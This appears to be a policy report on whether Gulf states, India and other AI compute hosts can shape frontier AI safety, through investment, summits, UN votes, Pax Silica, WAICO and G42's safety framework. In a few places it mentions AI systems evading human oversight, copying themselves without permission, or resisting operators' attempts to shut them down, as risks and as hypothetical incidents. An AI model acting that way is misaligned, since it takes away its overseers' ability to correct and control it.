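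A joint statement of this kind is the most realistic request Gulf funds could make of developers. They could ask for independent tests before each major release, or for audits of how well the company protects model weights. It would require little of them and wouldn't need a vote. In 2021 the small investment firm Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with about 0.02% of the shares, because much larger investors backed it. No such campaign could succeed against Anthropic's founders, but they might find it awkward to refuse their biggest shareholders something the company says it wants.

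MGX has an unusual reason to go further because it owns parts of three rival developers. A fund with a stake in a single developer loses if that developer slows down and its rivals don't. MGX would lose much less from a slowdown that applied to all three, and thezvi reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. However, MGX has also invested in data centres, which are worth more the faster AI grows, and competition authorities would scrutinise a shareholder who coordinated three competitors. Nothing suggests that MGX thinks about its holdings this way.

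### Favour in Washington

Some critics worry more about what Gulf money buys from the US government. EnterpriseAM reports that Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi company, bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that Sheikh Tahnoun was behind Aryam and that the two sides signed the deal four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. At Anthropic's offer price, $500 million would have bought about 0.03% of the company.

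The evidence for the purchase and its price is this reporting. The link to chip approvals remains an allegation, which the company and the White House deny. The two governments agreed a framework for chip exports in May 2025, and the first large approvals followed in November. That timing is consistent with the allegation, but equally consistent with other explanations, since Nvidia wanted the sales and the administration favoured exporting American AI in general.

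Saudi Arabia is a useful but imperfect comparison. Humain got the same allowance of chips in November 2025 without any reported Saudi stake in World Liberty, so the UAE may not have needed to buy one. But Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund had invested $2 billion in the firm of Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, in 2021, so the kingdom had business ties to the family too. The UAE has had better terms since July, but its closer defence ties could explain them. Emails and testimony from the Democrats' inquiries would be better evidence than the dates.

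If the allegation is true, the money bought chips, and nobody has claimed it bought anything related to safety. It would also mean that a payment can loosen an American condition on Gulf compute. A safety condition on G42's chips would then be more secure in a statute than in a licence, because an administration can't change a statute without Congress.

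## Summits, United Nations votes and coalitions

A government that can't influence a developer by hosting its compute or owning its shares can still try to influence the rules. India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia attend the AI summits and vote in the UN General Assembly. India and the UAE have also joined an American-led coalition on AI supply chains. Whether this gives them any influence over frontier developers depends partly on how each forum makes decisions and partly on what happens when the United States dislikes the result.

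### How the forums decide

Governments at the AI summits endorse a non-binding text rather than vote. The host government circulates a draft and other governments ask for changes. A country that objects to the final version can only decline to endorse it, but hosts want the major powers' endorsement and so have good reason to drop a clause those powers oppose. The host has the most influence because it chooses the themes and writes the first draft.

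Each of the UN General Assembly's 193 members has one vote. A resolution needs a majority of the yes and no votes, or two-thirds on questions that the UN Charter treats as important. The Assembly can only make recommendations on a subject like AI. The Security Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them, so it couldn't restrain an American or Chinese developer against the wishes of that developer's government.

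Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, for more than a decade in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. These talks require strict consensus, so any one government can block an agreement, which gives India more formal power there than in New York.

The G7, an invitation-only group of rich democracies, wrote a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, told the safety panel in Delhi that 25 organisations in nine countries had reported on how they follow it, according to Digital Watch Observatory. None of the host countries discussed here belongs to the G7, and the UN has no comparable reporting system for developers.

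### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories included India, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, the United States and China, but not Qatar or Malaysia.

The three governments went further in Seoul in May 2024. Their ministers joined a statement that named two kinds of severe risk: models that help terrorists build chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight. The signatories also promised to work out, before the next summit, the level at which such risks would become severe. China did not join the statement, which is the strongest text on catastrophic risk that the three governments have endorsed together.

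France and India jointly chaired the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It produced a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI but no such thresholds. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. Vice President JD Vance had warned against excessive regulation in his speech there.

India then hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published in full by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, has seven themes, which the organisers called chakras, including access to AI resources, skills, science and energy efficiency. It doesn't mention catastrophic risk, and the words "risk", "safety" and "harm" don't appear in it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. In the passage on secure and trusted AI, the governments agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the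 value of voluntary measures led by industry.

The embassy's copy lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers, including India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, the United States and China. Qatar and Malaysia are again missing. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, an Indian government reference page, gives a later total of 91. The text commits its endorsers to so little that Russia and Ukraine both endorsed it, as did Iran and Israel about a week before they were at war.

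It is hard to say how much of this was India's doing, because the move away from safety had begun in Paris and the American government would probably have refused a Bletchley-style text wherever the summit took place. India's contribution is clearer in the nine voluntary initiatives the declaration refers to, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of testing tools called the Trusted AI Commons. A host can evidently add its own projects to the final text, provided they impose no obligations on anyone.

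Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027 and the UAE will host in 2028, according to The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026). The Emirati summit is the best chance any compute host will have to put catastrophic risk back on the agenda. The UAE can point to G42, which has already published a framework for severe risks and signed a preliminary agreement in Delhi with Credo AI, an American company, on risk-monitoring tools and training for governments. An initiative on protecting model weights in foreign data centres, or on reporting incidents there, would fit the UAE's interests and could enter the declaration as India's nine initiatives did. The United States might still stay away if it saw the proposal as regulation, and the UAE would be reluctant to risk that while its chips depend on American permission.

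### How the hosts have voted

The General Assembly has recorded several votes since 2023 on matters close to catastrophic risk. In the table, "not opposed" means that a country wasn't listed as voting against or abstaining, so it either voted in favour or didn't vote. The figures in the headings are votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Country | Autonomous weapons, December 2023 (152–4–11) | Autonomous weapons, December 2024 (166–3–15) | AI in nuclear command, in committee, November 2025 (115–8–44) | Members of the scientific panel on AI, February 2026 (117–2–2) |
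|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Against | Abstained | Probably against | Not opposed |
| UAE | Abstained | Not opposed | Unconfirmed | Not opposed |
| Saudi Arabia | Abstained | Abstained | Unconfirmed | Not opposed |
| Qatar | Not opposed | Not opposed | Unconfirmed | Not opposed |
| Malaysia | Not opposed | Not opposed | Unconfirmed | Not opposed |

The countries that host AI compute don't vote as a bloc at the UN, and neither do the Gulf states. The 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons only asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, yet India joined Russia, Belarus and Mali in opposing it. India abstained on the 2024 resolution, which arranged consultations in New York. Saudi Arabia abstained both times, while the UAE abstained only in 2023.

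India objected mainly that the Geneva talks were the right forum for the subject and that a second process would undermine them. Because India could block an agreement in Geneva, this position also protected its freedom to build such weapons. This record is a reason to doubt that India will lead on binding limits for military AI.

The resolution, which Mexico sponsored, dealt with the danger of building AI into nuclear command, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and order a launch. This vote has the most direct bearing on mass death. The nuclear-armed states were the resolution's main opponents, apparently including India. The other four hosts have no nuclear weapons, so they would have given up little by voting in favour.

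The scientific panel was less divisive. The Assembly agreed its terms without a vote in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, including Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, the following February. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments. The UAE and Saudi Arabia depend on Washington but didn't join it in opposing the panel. That may show some independence, though 72 countries took no part in the vote, and staying away is an easy way to avoid offending either side.

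None of the hosts' votes changed a result. If all five had voted against the 2023 resolution, it would still have passed by at least 150 votes to 8. A host has more influence when it drafts a resolution or persuades others to sponsor it, and for this India's standing among developing countries matters more than its single vote.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The State Department launched it in December 2025 without India, although India's three partners in the Quad (the United States, Japan and Australia) took part (ETV Bharat, *US Announces New 'Pax Silica' Initiative With 8 Nations*, 2025).

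Qatar and the UAE signed on to Pax Silica, the US-led alliance to secure AI and chip supply chains, early in 2026. India followed on 20 February, the same week as its summit, according to Roy (2026), *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*. Saudi Arabia had not joined when the UAE did. Gulf News' *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains* reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the initiative, pointed out that Saudi Arabia had its own bilateral AI deal with the US and didn't say whether he would invite it.

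Membership figures for Pax Silica vary because there are two documents. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 7 countries that signed the main declaration at the launch and 25 by August 2026. A separate statement on AI opportunities, from a summit in June, had 35 signatories, including the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain. It commits them to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

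That commitment isn't a treaty either, but it is awkward for anyone who wants the Gulf states to impose safety conditions. Requiring a data centre's tenants to report incidents could probably pass as compatible with growth, but a licensing scheme for frontier models couldn't.

Pax Silica also contains the most useful proposal any host has made on catastrophic risk, although it is meant to reassure Washington about chip smuggling. The UAE offered the group a system that would let others verify where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, as Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports. A halt on dangerous training, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would need much the same information.

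On 15 November 2026 ten participants, including India, the UAE and Qatar, signed a further declaration in San Francisco. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), uses "super intelligence" or SI to mean ordinary AI. According to Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026), this is because Donald Trump signed an executive order renaming AI. The ten agreed to set up five working groups. One will deal with "SI security and resilience", and a host could raise the theft of model weights there with American officials. Another will deal with "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and will presumably favour fewer restrictions.

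### The Shanghai organisation

China's counterpart is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the conference that opened the next day and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

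By 12 August there were 38 founding states, none of them in the G7 or the EU. The figure comes from *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column by Anna Sytnik in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that also goes through the agreement. Each member has one vote on the council. Members look for consensus first and can then decide by a two-thirds majority, so if all 38 voted, 26 could overrule the other 12, and on paper China could be among those outvoted.

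Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council for BRICS and isn't hostile to the project, thinks preparing decisions matters more than voting on them. The secretariat is in Shanghai, the Chinese government keeps the treaty documents, and nothing limits how much of the budget a single donor may provide. The agreement creates no standing independent body of scientists and covers only civilian AI, not autonomous weapons or nuclear command.

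Safety is among the organisation's stated aims, but its members mostly want access to AI technology. At its first summit, in Beijing in November, Iran's delegates asked for affordable chips and models for all countries and proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. The organisation appeals to a compute host like Malaysia as a second source of technology if the United States tightens its export licences again.

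| Country | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Member since early 2026 | No confirmed signature |
| Qatar | Member since early 2026 | No confirmed signature |
| India | Member since February 2026 | Not a founder (July 2026) |
| Saudi Arabia | Not a member (January 2026) | No confirmed signature |
| Malaysia | No confirmed signature | Founder, July 2026 |
| Oman | No confirmed signature | Founder, July 2026 |
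| Singapore | Founder, December 2025 | Considering an invitation (August 2026) |
| Kazakhstan | Member since June 2026 | Founder, July 2026 |

The Malaysian entry comes from *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026), and the Omani entry from *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body* (Ameerudheen, 2026).

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, lists four strategies for middle powers. They can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several sources. The UAE has clearly chosen to align. Kazakhstan is hedging by joining both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation, and it may be the first country to face consequences for doing so. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that it could expel Pax Silica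 members that also join the Chinese organisation, though so far this is only a draft.

If the warning became policy, host governments would have to choose a side, which would be easy for those that rely on Nvidia chips. The policy would also make a worldwide agreement on AI harder to reach, because fewer governments would have working relations with both sides.

### India as a broker

Among the host countries, India has the best claim to influence beyond its vote. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026), a London School of Economics study, explains how such influence could work.

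The argument is that governments can't check one another's claims by inspecting the models, because nobody can fully explain how a large model arrives at an output, even with access to its weights. They rely instead on audits, certificates and published procedures, which shifts power towards whoever designs the procedures or persuades others of their purpose. Tran thinks some middle powers are well placed to do this because they have technical skill and close ties to both superpowers, and calls them technological swing states.

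Tran describes three methods. South Korea's is delay, and it gained time to plan by winning American exemptions that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep bringing US equipment into their Chinese factories. Singapore writes procedures that others can adopt, such as its governance framework for AI. India works on the broader question of what the rules should achieve.

This last method works because governments don't agree on what makes AI safe or fair, so a simple, attractive goal proposed early can become the focus of negotiations. India promotes phrases like "AI for All" in the G20, the Quad and talks with South-East Asia, where it deals with governments that seldom deal with one another. Once enough countries accept the phrase, a great power that ignores it looks selfish, so great powers begin to mention development in their own proposals. India has then changed what others want without offering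 them anything. Tran's main example is India's G20 presidency in 2023, when the discussion moved from precaution and security towards inclusion and innovation.

Tran wrote before the New Delhi summit and expected it to strengthen India's position. This was a good forecast of the wording, since both superpowers endorsed a text built on India's themes. The endorsement is weaker evidence of influence, because India asked Washington for something Washington already wanted. Stronger evidence would be a case where the United States had to accept a framing it disliked, and there is no clear example of that in AI. Tran is careful not to claim that a central position in diplomatic networks leads directly to leverage, and the study uses the terms of network theory without measuring anything.

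Redefining the problem has so far shifted attention away from catastrophic risk. The Bletchley summit defined the problem as dangerous models in a few laboratories, and the New Delhi summit defined it as unequal access. India could redefine it again. If its government became worried about AI-assisted pandemics, it could present protection against them as a matter of public health in poor countries, which many delegations would find easier to support than a British or American warning about losing control of superintelligence.

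India's room to act as a broker may be shrinking, though. A broker is useful when the two sides can't deal with each other directly and both trust it. India has joined Pax Silica and stayed out of WAICO's founding group, and Washington and Beijing have had their own channel since September.

### When the United States objects

An American diplomat told the General Assembly in February that the scientific panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The vote and the panel went ahead anyway. The panel can collect and assess published evidence, and its reports may persuade some governments. But it has no right to see developers' tests, so American companies can carry on as before.

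Two nuclear treaties offer older comparisons. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. In 1996, India blocked consensus on the test-ban treaty in Geneva, so Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3. India tested weapons two years later and the treaty has never entered into force, yet only North Korea has tested since 1998. Unlike the weapons ban, the test ban had the support of the United States and the other main nuclear powers, which had already stopped testing. The large majority helped to isolate the countries that held out, but it couldn't replace the agreement of the main nuclear powers.

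The Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN in September 2025. The call is a campaign by researchers and organisations, not a UN decision. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on an enforceable worldwide ban on certain uses and behaviours of AI. Its examples include AI control of nuclear launches and systems that copy themselves without permission. By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on any such limits.

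Jaan Tallinn argued at the Delhi panel that the rest of the world has more people and economic power than the leading AI countries, and so could act if the public pressed for it. He may be right that it has more of both, but the General Assembly can't use its members' economic power. Governments that signed a pledge for growth in June would have to be willing to use it themselves against the country that supplies their chips.

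The other proposal involves the United States and China, the two governments that could bind the main developers. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November. The Business Times' *Waico* treats the dialogue as a practical attempt to put guardrails on the technology contest. Neither government has announced limits on training or release, and no third country takes part in the dialogue.

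| | Call for red lines | US–China dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Campaigners, researchers and organisations, who want all governments to join | Two governments |
| What it asks for | Bans on specific uses and behaviours, with enforcement | Talks and an incident channel |
| Power over frontier developers | None unless governments adopt it | Direct, through American and Chinese law |
| Openings for host countries | Sponsor a resolution or write the limits into site permits | Offer a venue, or data from sites on their territory |

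The dialogue is more likely to change what developers do, even though it asks for less. The hosts could be useful to it later, if Washington and Beijing ever agreed to limit large training runs and needed neutral ground for inspections. Until then, a UN text may help the hosts most by giving them political cover. If Abu Dhabi asked OpenAI for incident reports on its own initiative, American officials might see an ally making trouble, but by citing a resolution that 150 countries supported, it would be following a common standard.

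Evidence that a vote changed a developer's conduct would have to show each step between the two. Suppose the 2028 summit in the UAE agreed that operators of large data centres must report serious AI incidents. The first sign would be a permit or contract that contained the duty. The next would be an operator filing reports it hadn't planned to file. The evidence would be stronger if the operator reported on its sites in Abu Dhabi before those in Texas, since a company that reports everywhere may have decided to do so anyway. The duty would also have to remain in force after a complaint from the US government.

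No vote or declaration so far meets that standard. The promises companies made in Seoul, which led to G42's framework, come closest. But Britain and South Korea obtained them directly from the companies, without a vote, and several leading developers already had such frameworks.

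## Whether engagement changes what host governments do

Two AI risk organisations helped G42 write the safety framework it had promised at the Seoul summit. Nobody else in the host countries seems to have produced a document on catastrophic risk with such help, so G42's case is the best evidence on whether outsiders can change anything there. India and Saudi Arabia also made promises at the early summits, but AI risk organisations had little part in what followed.

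### G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute

G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish the frameworks they had promised. G42 published its framework four days before the summit opened, according to Aletihad's *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025). The institute missed the deadline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists it as one of six signatories without a framework, along with France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI.

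G42's advisers were METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and SaferAI, a French one that rates how companies manage risk. The framework they helped with covers models that G42 builds. The company tests these throughout their life for two abilities: helping someone make a biological weapon, and automating cyberattacks. If a model comes close to a level that G42 considers hazardous, the company strengthens its safeguards or limits the model's release. G42's online summary arranges the safeguards on two scales:

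| Level | Against misuse by users | Against theft of the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | Little protection; G42 may publish the weights |
| 2 | Real-time monitoring, filters on prompts, detection of unusual behaviour | Access controls and simulated attacks |
| 3 | Adversarial testing and release in phases | Encryption, and access only when several people approve |
| 4 | Maximum safety protocols | Maximum security measures |

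The summary does not yet cover loss of control, and lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as "potential future additions". Aletihad, which carried a story from the Emirati state news agency, includes autonomous decision-making among the risks that already have thresholds, but the company's own description is more reliable. The omission is awkward because the UAE joined the ministers' statement at Seoul, which covered loss of control.

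A governance board of four G42 officers (the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel) checks whether the company follows the framework. G42 (2025) also promised independent audits and public transparency measures, which Aletihad describes as internal audits, a yearly external review and a transparency report. Since no outsider sits on the board, the external review is the only independent check. A year after the framework was published, the company's summary page mentioned no completed review and still described the rollout as a plan, although its third phase was due to start twelve months in. G42 may have done the work without announcing it there.

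The framework doesn't appear to have changed since February 2025. It was one of twelve published policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), whose December edition includes several other developers' updates. Failing to update is a weakness when models improve this fast, but Stelling and colleagues found that some companies weakened their commitments when they revised them, without explaining why.

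The study scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 came third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which is an investor in G42. The last column below shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion.

| Dimension | G42 | Median of twelve | Anthropic | Best answers combined |
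|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 17% | 16% | 26% | 47% |
| Setting limits and measuring against them | 18% | 17% | 21% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 24% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 38% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 24% | 18% | 34% | 54% |

G42's lead over the median comes almost entirely from governance, which covers who makes decisions, who audits them and what the company publishes. In the other three dimensions it is one to three percentage points ahead. It scored 90%, the highest of all twelve, for describing the security measures that go with each threshold, which matters to a country that hosts many other companies' servers, but it scored zero for giving those measures a measurable standard.

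These grades should be read with some caution. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. It also graded the framework, using criteria it had developed in an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. SaferAI's advice may have improved the framework, or it may have taught G42 what the graders look for, and the score doesn't show which. The study also grades what companies write rather than what they do. For example, it notes that xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation results its framework had promised.

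Comparing the two Emirati signatories gives a rough idea of what the outside help achieved. Both are in the same city and both promised to publish a framework, but only G42, which had help from METR and SaferAI, did so. G42 also had other reasons to publish. It had just accepted Microsoft's money along with an assurance agreement on responsible AI, and it needed Washington's permission for its chips. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body, had less need to show that it was responsible. The advisers probably affected what the framework contains more than whether G42 published one. If so, engagement works best with organisations that already want a framework but don't know how to write one.

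The institute's missing framework may matter more in one way, because anyone can download the weights of its Falcon models and the institute can't withdraw them afterwards. Falcon has generally trailed the frontier, which limits the danger for now. An easy first request for an AI risk organisation in Abu Dhabi would be that the institute publish the framework it promised in 2024.

### India's institute and guidelines

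India's government announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission. It chose a hub that coordinates work at universities and other bodies instead of a laboratory with a large staff of its own. There is no reliable figure for the institute's headcount, and one would be of little use, since researchers in such a network stay on their universities' payrolls.

The mission's original budget, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, was about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years. Compute received 44% of it. "Safe and Trusted AI", the part that the institute later joined, received 20.46 crore rupees (about $2.5 million), or 0.2%. Britain had put about fifty times as much, £100 million, into the taskforce that became its own institute. India's allocation predates its institute, so later budgets may have allocated more to safety.

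India's AI safety institute can't require a company to hand over a model, and if it found a dangerous ability it could only advise. Schwab and colleagues list it with the British, Canadian, German and Australian institutes as a dedicated AI body without enforcement powers. There is no clear public record of it testing a frontier model. The August 2026 mapping of AI rules describes India as a country that publishes testing methods and leaves others to apply them.

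India's information technology ministry published its AI governance guidelines in November 2025. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, drafted them. They rely mainly on existing law and voluntary measures. Most of the text concerns everyday harms, but some of it bears on catastrophic risk. The guidelines ask for human approval before an AI system takes a critical action on its own, and for tests of whether people can control a system. Schwab and colleagues found only four provisions on testing controllability in all twenty jurisdictions. One is India's, and the other three are in a single framework from the Australian state of New South Wales.

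The guidelines also propose a national database of AI incidents, with no penalty attached to reporting. Schwab and colleagues treat the lack of a penalty as deliberate, since people may report more honestly without fear of punishment, but it also leaves companies free to report nothing. CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, already expects organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours, and its guidance includes attacks made with AI. But a model that gave someone useful advice on a pathogen, or resisted its operators' attempt to shut it down, would break no computer security rule and would probably not trigger a report.

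Outside influence on the guidelines is plausible, but no AI risk organisation can show that a particular sentence is there because of its work. Ravindran sat on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, which covers loss of control at length, before leading the committee whose text asks for controllability tests. The idea may have reached Delhi that way. But many people were discussing loss of control by 2025, and the government says the draft drew more than 2,500 submissions, so it could also have come from elsewhere.

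The governments' promise at Seoul to define when a model's risks become severe is easier to check. None of the Indian or Emirati prohibitions in the twenty-jurisdiction mapping takes effect at a defined level of capability, so neither country's civilian rules have turned that promise into a working limit.

### Saudi Arabia

The Saudi Data and AI Authority, which the government created in 2019, is mainly responsible for Saudi Arabia's AI policy. The authority has published seven ethical principles, among them fairness, privacy, and reliability and safety. It sorts AI systems by risk, from little or none up to unacceptable. In January 2024 it added guidelines on generative AI, one set for government bodies and one for the public. All of this is guidance, mostly about privacy, bias and misinformation.

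Saudi Arabia has worked closely on AI with one outside body, the UN agency UNESCO, which approved an international centre for AI research and ethics in Riyadh in 2023. UNESCO cares about AI ethics and could give the centre official status. This suggests that the Saudi government will build institutions on a partner's subject when the partner can offer something the government wants. AI risk organisations have less prestige to offer, although a role in testing advanced models might appeal to a government that wants to be seen as an AI power.

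Saudi Arabia's record on catastrophic risk consists of signatures at Bletchley and Seoul and a nominee on the International AI Safety Report's panel. No Saudi company has a published framework on METR's list. Humain didn't exist when companies signed the Seoul commitments, but it could still join, as four companies did after the summit. If Humain trains its own models on the chips it has ordered, a framework like G42's would be a modest request, and METR and SaferAI have already helped a company in a similar position.

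AI risk organisations may already have missed a better opening in Saudi Arabia. In April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator published a draft "Global AI Hub Law" and gave the public a month to comment. The law would let foreign governments and companies set up digital embassies in the kingdom. Its final wording could decide whether Saudi officials may ever enter these sites to ask how operators guard their model weights. An expert could have proposed an exception for serious safety incidents in a two-page letter, but no AI risk organisation is known to have sent one. Engagement with Saudi Arabia is better described as hardly tried than as failed.

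### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

The August 2026 mapping allows a wider comparison, though Qatar and Malaysia are missing from it as well as Saudi Arabia. Five researchers searched laws, official guidance, strategies and bills in twenty jurisdictions between 8 June and 30 July, counting the EU as one. They looked for provisions on general-purpose AI, the class of models that includes chatbots, in four areas:

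- assessment of risks to a whole sector or society
- testing of models and checking of claims about them
- prohibitions, and ways of detecting breaches
- reporting of serious incidents

When a completed search of an area turned up nothing, the team recorded the absence as a finding. They collected 382 provisions from 101 documents and confirmed 205 absences. The AI model Claude Opus helped to extract about 80% of the records, and a researcher checked each against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. Nobody on the team was fluent in Arabic, so they used AI translation for Arabic texts, which makes the Emirati entries a little less certain than the Indian ones. They excluded military and national security rules in every jurisdiction.

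Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law. The EU and Brazil have more than half of the binding provisions, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none. Of the two host countries, India has one binding provision out of 20 and the UAE has two out of 32, about 6% combined.

| | India | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Binding provisions | 1, on online platforms | 2, in the Dubai International Financial Centre |
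| Risk assessment | 1 provision | 2 provisions |
| Testing | Published methods, and proposals for banks | 15 provisions, mainly guidance from the central bank and a federal ministry, and certification in the Dubai centre |
| Incident reporting | 5 provisions, none on companies that build models | None |
| Main AI bodies | A safety institute without enforcement powers | Two bodies with enforcement powers |

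Schwab and colleagues state in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models, but in their detailed findings they count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as such a duty. The claim still holds for India and the UAE. Under the rules the study mapped, a frontier developer that opened a data centre in Hyderabad or Abu Dhabi would have no binding local duty to test a model before running it there.

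The UAE's rules address catastrophic risk more directly than their legal force suggests. Only 24 of the prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions concern what a system is able to do, and ten of these are Emirati. The UAE also accounts for nearly three-quarters of the prohibitions that deal with loss of control. Its ethics principles say, for example, that AI shouldn't autonomously hurt or deceive people. An official in Abu Dhabi who has helped write such a text will be familiar with the subject. But the principles are advisory, and the government gave up nothing by publishing them.

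Counting laws may also be the wrong way to measure what a monarchy does about AI. In 2026 the UAE's central bank issued guidance asking licensed institutions to have outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. The guidance is advisory, but a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. Only four of the 31 AI-specific bodies in the mapping have enforcement powers, and two of those are Emirati: the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, and a federal authority for AI and data dating from June 2026. A third is an office proposed in a Kenyan bill that hasn't passed.

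Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed chairs the council, so the regulator answers to the same person as G42 and MGX. Persuading him could change Emirati practice in a few weeks, without a bill or a vote. He could reverse the change just as quickly, and nobody in the country could hold G42 to a promise he no longer wanted it to keep. In India, a rule would take years and thousands of submissions, but it would be much harder to drop quietly.

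Some useful changes would need only a small addition to an existing rule. India could add dangerous model behaviour to the events that organisations report to CERT-In. The UAE does not require anyone to report AI incidents, but its central bank supervises the country's banks and could ask them to report AI failures. Schwab and colleagues point to a precedent in Dubai's financial centre, which in 2026 created a certification scheme to check compliance with prohibitions it had issued in 2023. None of these steps would cover OpenAI's training runs, but they would give each government people whose job is to receive and understand reports of AI going wrong.

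### Respectability, money and people

The moral objection to engagement is strongest in the Gulf. The UAE has kept the human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor in prison since 2017. In 2019 the New York Times reported that ToTok, a messaging app with links to G42, was a tool of Emirati surveillance, which its makers denied. Saudi courts have given long sentences for posts on social media. An AI risk organisation that helps a state-backed company look responsible may help the state look responsible too. This has already happened on a small scale, when the Emirati news agency's story on the framework mentioned the support of METR and SaferAI, which it called "leading AI risk experts".

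Some safety measures are also surveillance measures. At level 2 of its framework, G42 monitors how people use a model in real time and filters what they type. A filter that catches a question about growing a pathogen could also catch one about organising a protest, and in a country without independent courts or press, the government decides which of the two matters. In India, courts and newspapers can challenge misuse, but police and ministries would be tempted by the same tools.

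The usual argument for engagement, that the data centres will be built whether or not safety organisations take part and that staying away frees nobody from prison, supports some kinds of work but not others. Protecting model weights from theft, or testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, adds little to a state's power over its critics, while designing systems that monitor users adds a lot. An organisation could limit itself to the first kind of work, publish its advice, refuse joint announcements, and decide beforehand what would make it leave. It would lose some access, and a ministry that mostly wanted publicity would probably lose interest, which would be useful to learn early.

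An organisation that depends on Gulf funds may hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses them, and readers may doubt its findings even when it doesn't. SaferAI's double role shows that a conflict can also arise from advice alone. Ratings depend heavily on the choice of criteria. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% under SaferAI's scheme, while another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5% and 20%. A fairly simple remedy is for one organisation to advise, a different one to grade, and a funder with no stake in the company to pay them both.

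Host governments can also question the financial interests behind AI risk organisations. Jaan Tallinn, who called for a slowdown at the Delhi summit, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. An Indian or Emirati official might reasonably wonder whether a safety rule that burdens local developers would also protect an American company's lead. Advisers will have an easier time in Delhi if they disclose their funders without being asked and propose rules that apply equally to American tenants of data centres.

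The last objection is that the field can't spare the people. Someone with a rare understanding of frontier models may well do more good in Washington, and Leicht's warning about credibility strengthens the objection if work abroad makes that person less welcome there. But much of the useful work in host countries doesn't need such a person. Drafting a reporting rule for CERT-In takes someone who knows Indian administrative law, and few of those people would otherwise be advising the US Congress. Five researchers gathered the data for the twenty-jurisdiction mapping in less than eight weeks, which suggests that such work doesn't need many people or much time.

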